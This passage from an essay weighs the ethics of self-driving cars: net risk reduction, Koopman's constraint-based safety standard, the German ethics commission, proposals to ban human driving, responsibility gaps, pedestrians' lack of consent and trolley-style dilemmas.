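The fourth premise also requires a comparison with the best alternative, which may not be today's traffic. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes hypothetical self-driving cars with 10% fewer deaths than the average car, but only because they all have automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The software drives worse than a person would in the same car. In that case, society should encourage automatic emergency braking in cars driven by people, without the self-driving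 software. Waymo's advantage doesn't seem to come mainly from newer safety equipment, since Swiss Re found nearly as large a reduction in insurance claims when it compared Waymo's fleet only with newer cars.

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) included a version of this argument in its 20 rules. It held that the state should license automated driving only if it is expected to cause less harm than human driving, which the commission called a positive balance of risks. If the balance is positive, the commission held, accidents that no available technology could prevent are no reason to keep the cars off the road. But it also put the protection of individuals ahead of all other utilitarian considerations, so it treated fewer deaths as necessary but not sufficient for licensing.

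### From allowing the cars to banning human drivers

If self-driving cars become safer than human drivers, it might become wrong for people to drive. In *When Human Beings Are Like Drunk Robots* (2017), Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard of Monash University argued that companies shouldn't sell self-driving cars until they are safer than human drivers. They also argued that once the cars are safer for other road users, the law should forbid people to drive, because anyone who did would be exposing others to needless risk, as drunk drivers do now.

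Bhargava and Berkey develop this reasoning in more detail in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*. Their main premise is that people must not choose a means that is significantly more dangerous to others when a safer one is equally available and about as effective and burdensome. They think a slightly stronger principle best explains why drunk driving is wrong. We expect drunk people to put up with great inconvenience, such as a long walk home, to avoid killing someone. A sober driver would face less inconvenience in switching to an equally convenient self-driving car.

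Crash figures give the comparison with drunk driving some support. American studies suggest that drivers at the legal alcohol limit are roughly three to four times as likely to crash as sober ones. By Waymo's figures, human drivers have about 13 times as many crashes that injure pedestrians as its cars do over the same distance. But those figures describe the average driver. In the reconstructed Chandler crashes, a simulated driver who was always sober, attentive and as cautious as Waymo did almost as well as the software. Someone who drove like that would add little risk by taking the wheel, though nobody can be sure of staying attentive on every trip.

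Bhargava and Berkey's conclusion that people have a duty to use self-driving cars applies only when the cars are as easy to get as ordinary cars, cost about the same, work as well for people's journeys and are safer for others. They also limit it to Level 5 cars, which can drive anywhere and don't yet exist. Sparrow and Howard expect any ban on human driving to begin with new cars, because people keep their cars for about a decade and some are attached to driving.

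The German commission thought that introducing self-driving cars might be ethically required if they could prevent a lot of harm, but that greater safety alone couldn't justify forcing people to use them. It considered the ability to refuse a technology part of freedom, and counted the enjoyment of driving among the things people would lose. Dakota Digital Academy's *A Duty to Use Autonomous Vehicles* similarly notes that it is much easier to show that an act is permissible than to show that failing to do it is wrong.

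Both sides cite compulsory vaccination. Bhargava and Berkey argue that the main reasons for it also support compulsory self-driving cars. The commission used it to show that a policy can be in everyone's interest even if it harms a few people, yet rejected compulsory automation on grounds of freedom. That objection is convincing for risks that drivers take with their own lives, but weaker for risks to pedestrians, because speed limits and drink-driving laws already restrict drivers to protect other people. The best reason not to ban human driving today is that most people have nothing to replace it with.

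### Who bears the remaining risk

Philip Koopman agrees that self-driving cars should cause no more harm overall than human drivers, but thinks society should require more. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he imagines that every car in the United States becomes self-driving overnight and annual road deaths fall from about 40,000 to 10,000, but all 10,000 victims are children in marked school crossings, hit by speeding cars that have just run a red light. Koopman doesn't expect this to happen, but uses it to show that the total number of deaths can't be all that matters.

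The example is persuasive partly because the cars break the law, their makers could presumably fix the fault, and children are in far more danger than before. Roughly 1,100 children under 15 die on American roads each year, so the number of children killed would rise about ninefold while everyone else's risk fell to zero. Suppose instead that the cars killed 500 people a year, all children at school crossings. The headlines would still be terrible, and the company would still have to stop its cars running red lights, but children would be safer than they are today. Raising one group's risk is therefore more objectionable than concentrating the remaining deaths in that group.

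Koopman's scenario also has a better solution than accepting or rejecting the whole fleet. If people drove near schools and the cars drove everywhere else, hardly anyone would die. Regulators can often restrict a fleet in this way while engineers fix a fault, as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways. The lives-saved argument supports replacing human drivers with self-driving cars, but it doesn't justify leaving a dangerous fault unfixed.

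Koopman calls a pattern of incidents with something in common a *risk hot spot*. The common feature can be a type of victim, a broken traffic rule, a design fault or a failure to slow down in a risky place. Nobody has to be hurt for a hot spot to matter, so cars that repeatedly block fire engines or pass stopped school buses have one. He points out that companies already use the same idea when they advertise that computers don't drive drunk. His proposed standard is a list of separate constraints:

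| Constraint | How a fleet could fail it |
|---|---|
| No more harm overall than comparable human-driven cars | It kills more people per mile on the same streets |
| Defensive driving as good as a competent commercial driver's | It hits a car that ran a red light, although it had time to stop |
| No substantial rise in risk for any identifiable group | Fewer passengers die, but more pedestrians do |
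| No unresolved defect of the kind that leads to a recall | Its cars keep driving into floodwater |
| Obeying traffic rules unless there is a good reason not to | Its cars pass stopped school buses |
| No driving that could cost a person their licence | Its cars speed through red lights |
| Following industry safety standards | The company skips the hazard analysis they require |
| No added risk from the transport system as a whole | It draws passengers away from safer buses and trains |

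A fleet has to satisfy every constraint, and doing very well on one can't make up for failing another. Koopman compares this to needing both air and water, because extra air doesn't help someone dying of thirst. He took the approach from the economist Herbert Simon, who called it "satisficing", or finding a solution that is good enough in every respect instead of maximising a single number.

Applying the constraints rigidly could lead to more deaths. If a fleet saved 30,000 people a year but two more road workers died, keeping it off the road would be hard to defend. Koopman forbids only a "substantive" increase in a group's risk, and he accepts that a fleet that meets every constraint may save somewhat fewer lives at first. Regulators would also have to choose the groups in advance. If a fleet were exactly as safe as human drivers for each of 20 groups, there would be a 64% chance that at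 least one group appeared to be at higher risk by the usual 5% standard for statistical significance.

The last constraint is the most debatable. Koopman wants to count deaths per person instead of per mile, so that extra driving counts against the cars. One reader of his essay replied that trips people couldn't otherwise make have value. The reader added that a 40 mph limit on interstate highways would also prevent crashes, but society wouldn't accept it.

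The constraint against shifting risk has the most support elsewhere. According to Koopman and Widen, the European Commission expert group report *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) recommended that no category of road user should face more risk than before, even if total harm falls. It also suggested that self-driving cars drive in ways that reduce existing inequalities in risk. Waymo's record so far is reassuring for pedestrians and cyclists, whose injuries have fallen at least as much as everyone else's, but much less reassuring for road workers.

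### When different people die

Even if no group is worse off, self-driving cars kill some people who would otherwise have lived. *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, 2014) quotes an example from philosopher Patrick Lin in which self-driving cars cut annual deaths from 32,000 to 16,000. They might do this by saving 20,000 of the original victims and killing 4,000 people who would have survived. Lin found this troubling because society seems to be trading some people's lives for others'.

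Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin take the objection seriously, because they think a liberal state may not sacrifice one person's right to life for the benefit of others. They reply that we should judge a policy by the risks people face when society adopts it, before anyone knows who will die. By Lin's numbers, in a country of 320 million people, self-driving cars would cut the average person's yearly risk of dying in a crash from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000. Beforehand, the 4,000 victims, like everyone else, would have had good reason to prefer the cars. If a friend advises you to fly because it is safer than going by boat, the advice is good even if the plane crashes. Windscreens glued into the frame likewise make cars safer overall, although they occasionally delay a rescue and someone bleeds to death.

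However, lowering everyone's risk doesn't always justify the deaths involved. In the philosopher John Harris's "survival lottery", doctors kill a randomly chosen healthy person whenever the organs would save several patients. This could also improve everyone's chance of survival, yet most people think it would be murder. The doctors use their victim's body to save the others, whereas nobody benefits from a robotaxi hitting a pedestrian, and the company would have strong reasons to prevent it. Lin's 4,000 deaths are therefore more like the deaths from windscreens than those in the lottery, provided that the company tries to prevent them.

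Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin add that their reply fails if the cars raise the risk for an identifiable group. Careful drivers could be such a group. Sparrow and Howard note that a small share of drivers causes most deaths, so a car can be safer than the average driver without being safer than most drivers. Careful drivers who switched to such a car could face more risk than when they drove themselves.

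Sparrow and Howard think someone who counts only total deaths would introduce a self-driving car as soon as it reduced them, while someone who focuses on duties to each individual might wait until it was safer than most drivers, or even the best. They lean towards introducing it earlier, because people would also die during the wait. The conflict between the two views is mild if careful drivers can refuse to switch, but serious if the law forces them to. It also shrinks as the cars improve. A fleet with 80% fewer deaths than average would be safer than all but exceptionally safe drivers. A large safety margin therefore saves more lives and makes the cars easier to justify to each person.

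### When nobody is to blame

If a machine kills someone, the victim's family may have nobody to blame, unlike the family of someone killed by a drunk driver. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described this *responsibility gap* in 2004. It arises when "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them, according to a passage quoted in *The Start Button Problem* (2025). In *Responsibility Gaps* (2024), Da Silva gives the example of a self-driving car that makes a mistake its developers couldn't reasonably have predicted.

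Many mistakes leave no such gap. If managers know their cars drive into construction zones and keep them running anyway, the managers are to blame for what happens. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* describes two crashes from 2016. Google accepted partial responsibility when one of its self-driving cars collided with a bus, whereas Tesla stressed its customers' responsibility after a fatal crash on Autopilot. Both companies promised software updates, so they evidently had some control over whether such a crash would happen again.

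Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin thought it fair to hold the person in the car responsible for a crash only if that person could have prevented it. German drivers had an injury accident about once every 1.46 million kilometres, and a safer car would have one even less often. Hardly anyone could stay alert for so long with nothing to do. If the state blamed the passengers anyway, it would be publicly accusing them of a failure they couldn't have avoided, which Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin called a form of defamation.

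They propose sharing responsibility among everyone who uses self-driving cars, because all users knowingly take part in something that will injure other people, and the one whose car crashes is merely unlucky. All users should therefore pay for the harm, through a tax or compulsory insurance. A robotaxi company could pay and pass the cost on in its fares.

An insurance fund can compensate a victim's family, but the family may also want someone to admit having done wrong, which a fund can't do. The German commission went further than most and considered every death caused by an automated car a wrong, even if the manufacturer did everything that could reasonably be expected and so isn't liable. It compared such a death to one caused by a faulty airbag. On this view, even if society is right to allow the cars, it owes the victims more than an explanation that the cars save lives overall.

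Later philosophers have questioned whether "responsibility gap" is a useful idea. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, call it incoherent and would look instead for "control gaps", where a system has less control than morality requires. A car that can't reliably recognise a construction zone would have one. Looking for control gaps is useful in practice because engineers can do it before anyone dies, while the search for someone to blame starts afterwards. Veluwenkamp's *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) divides the idea into problems of knowledge and problems of control. *Responsibility gaps and technology* (2024) traces the problem to how we think about responsibility, not to any new technology.

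Even if self-driving cars sometimes leave nobody to blame for a death, that is a weak reason to keep human drivers. A pedestrian would be unwise to accept five times the risk of death just so that someone would be to blame. Human driving can also leave nobody to blame, as when a child runs out from behind a parked car and a careful driver can't stop. The stronger concern is that a company may take less care if nobody there has to answer for its mistakes. The solution is to decide who is answerable before the cars go into service.

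### Risk without consent

Unlike a robotaxi's passengers, the people crossing the street in front of it haven't chosen to be exposed to its risks. Schneier's post quotes an author of *Driving Intelligence: The Green Book*, who finds it odd that tests of self-driving cars continue despite many deaths, when regulators would surely have halted a drug trial. The author adds that a drug company can't avoid the rules by arguing that people would have died of cancer anyway.

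Several readers of the blog replied that this misunderstands drug trials. Patients die in many trials, and researchers look at whether more die with the new treatment than without it. The readers are right. The claim that self-driving cars have caused many deaths is also doubtful, because most deaths people associate with these cars involved driver assistance.

But patients in a drug trial have agreed to take part, and the readers' reply doesn't address that. Dakota Digital Academy's *When Safer Than Average Human Drivers* lists five factors that engineers use to judge whether a risk is acceptable. The first two are informed consent and voluntary acceptance of the risk, neither of which pedestrians have given. The other three are how the benefits compare with the risks, whether a safer alternative exists and how fairly the risks and benefits are spread.

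Sparrow and Howard observe that every human driver also endangers people who haven't consented to the risk, and that society tolerates this because it values travel. A robotaxi that replaces a more dangerous human driver reduces a risk that pedestrians already faced without their consent. Requiring every pedestrian's permission would also let one person block a change that made everyone else safer.

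The objection is much stronger when a car isn't yet known to be safer. A prototype killed Herzberg, and nobody had asked the people of Tempe whether they wanted to share the road with it. Koopman and Widen describe such tests as moving risk from future road users to present ones. In the earlier forecast, launching cars that were at first 10% more dangerous than human drivers saved far more lives over 50 years than waiting, so someone who counted only total deaths would approve. But the extra victims in the first years would die for a benefit that went mostly to other people, so Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's reply wouldn't justify their deaths.

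Emergency medicine research is a better comparison than ordinary drug trials. American rules let researchers test treatments on emergency patients who cannot consent, for example because they are unconscious. The patients must stand to benefit directly, and the researchers must consult the community, tell the public about the study before and after it, and have an independent committee monitor the results. A city could set similar conditions for a new robotaxi service. Some supporters of self-driving cars already accept part of this approach. Streetsblog NYC's *U.S. Should Scale Autonomous Vehicles Thoughtfully, Not Slam the Brakes* (2026), an opinion article, says the evidence for their safety is not mixed but still recommends pilot programmes, public reporting and clear safety benchmarks.

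### Choosing between victims

Many discussions of self-driving cars turn to the trolley problem, a puzzle about whether to let several people die or to kill one person to save them. The German commission's example is a car on a mountain road that must either hit children or drive over a cliff with its passenger. The puzzle concerns what a car should do once a death is unavoidable. How often cars may get into such situations is a separate question, and it matters much more for the number of deaths. If one fatal crash in 100 involved a choice of victims, changing how the cars choose would affect at most 1% of fatal crashes, while halving the crash rate would prevent 50% of them.

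The lives-saved argument can hold even if it is wrong for a car to swerve into one pedestrian to spare five people. Safer cars lower everyone's risk before anyone knows who will be hurt, whereas the swerving car picks out a particular victim. The commission therefore accepted that some accidents would still happen but prohibited "offsetting" victims against one another or choosing between them by age, sex or physical condition. It thought that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable if it lowered everyone's risk equally. It couldn't agree on what a car should do when several people are already in danger and it can save only some of them.

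A simple rule may cover most cases. *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* finds that swerving while braking is much riskier than an emergency stop in a straight line. Koopman and Widen suggest that a car that can't avoid harming someone may brake or steer to reduce the harm, but must not endanger anyone who wasn't already in danger. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes that trolley problems with self-driving cars add nothing new to ethical theory or to programming the cars.

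### Whether people will accept the deaths, and whether they should

In a thought experiment, Koopman asks which headline would get more attention, "30,000 lives saved" or one about 10,000 dead schoolchildren. The answer is a prediction about the public, as is Waymo executive Tekedra Mawakana's remark that society will accept a death caused by a robotaxi. Neither prediction settles whether the public's reaction would be justified. Slotkin argues that Americans are wrong to tolerate the more than 36,000 road deaths that already happen each year.

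The public can also be too strict. In most experiments, people blame a machine more than a person for the same crash, even when neither made a mistake. This reaction doesn't show that a death caused by a machine is worse for the victim. If voters banned a fleet that would have saved 100 people a year, 100 more people would die each year, however sincerely the voters objected.

Public opinion still matters to what society should do. A company that ignores it may provoke a ban, which would prevent its cars from saving lives. People who share the road with the cars also deserve to be heard about risks they can't avoid, and some of their objections are correct. Some of the developers interviewed in *The attachments of ‘autonomous’ vehicles* thought the solution was "educating the public". That might help someone who has never heard of Waymo's injury record, but it would do little for a road worker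 who knows the record and objects that the cars keep driving into construction zones.
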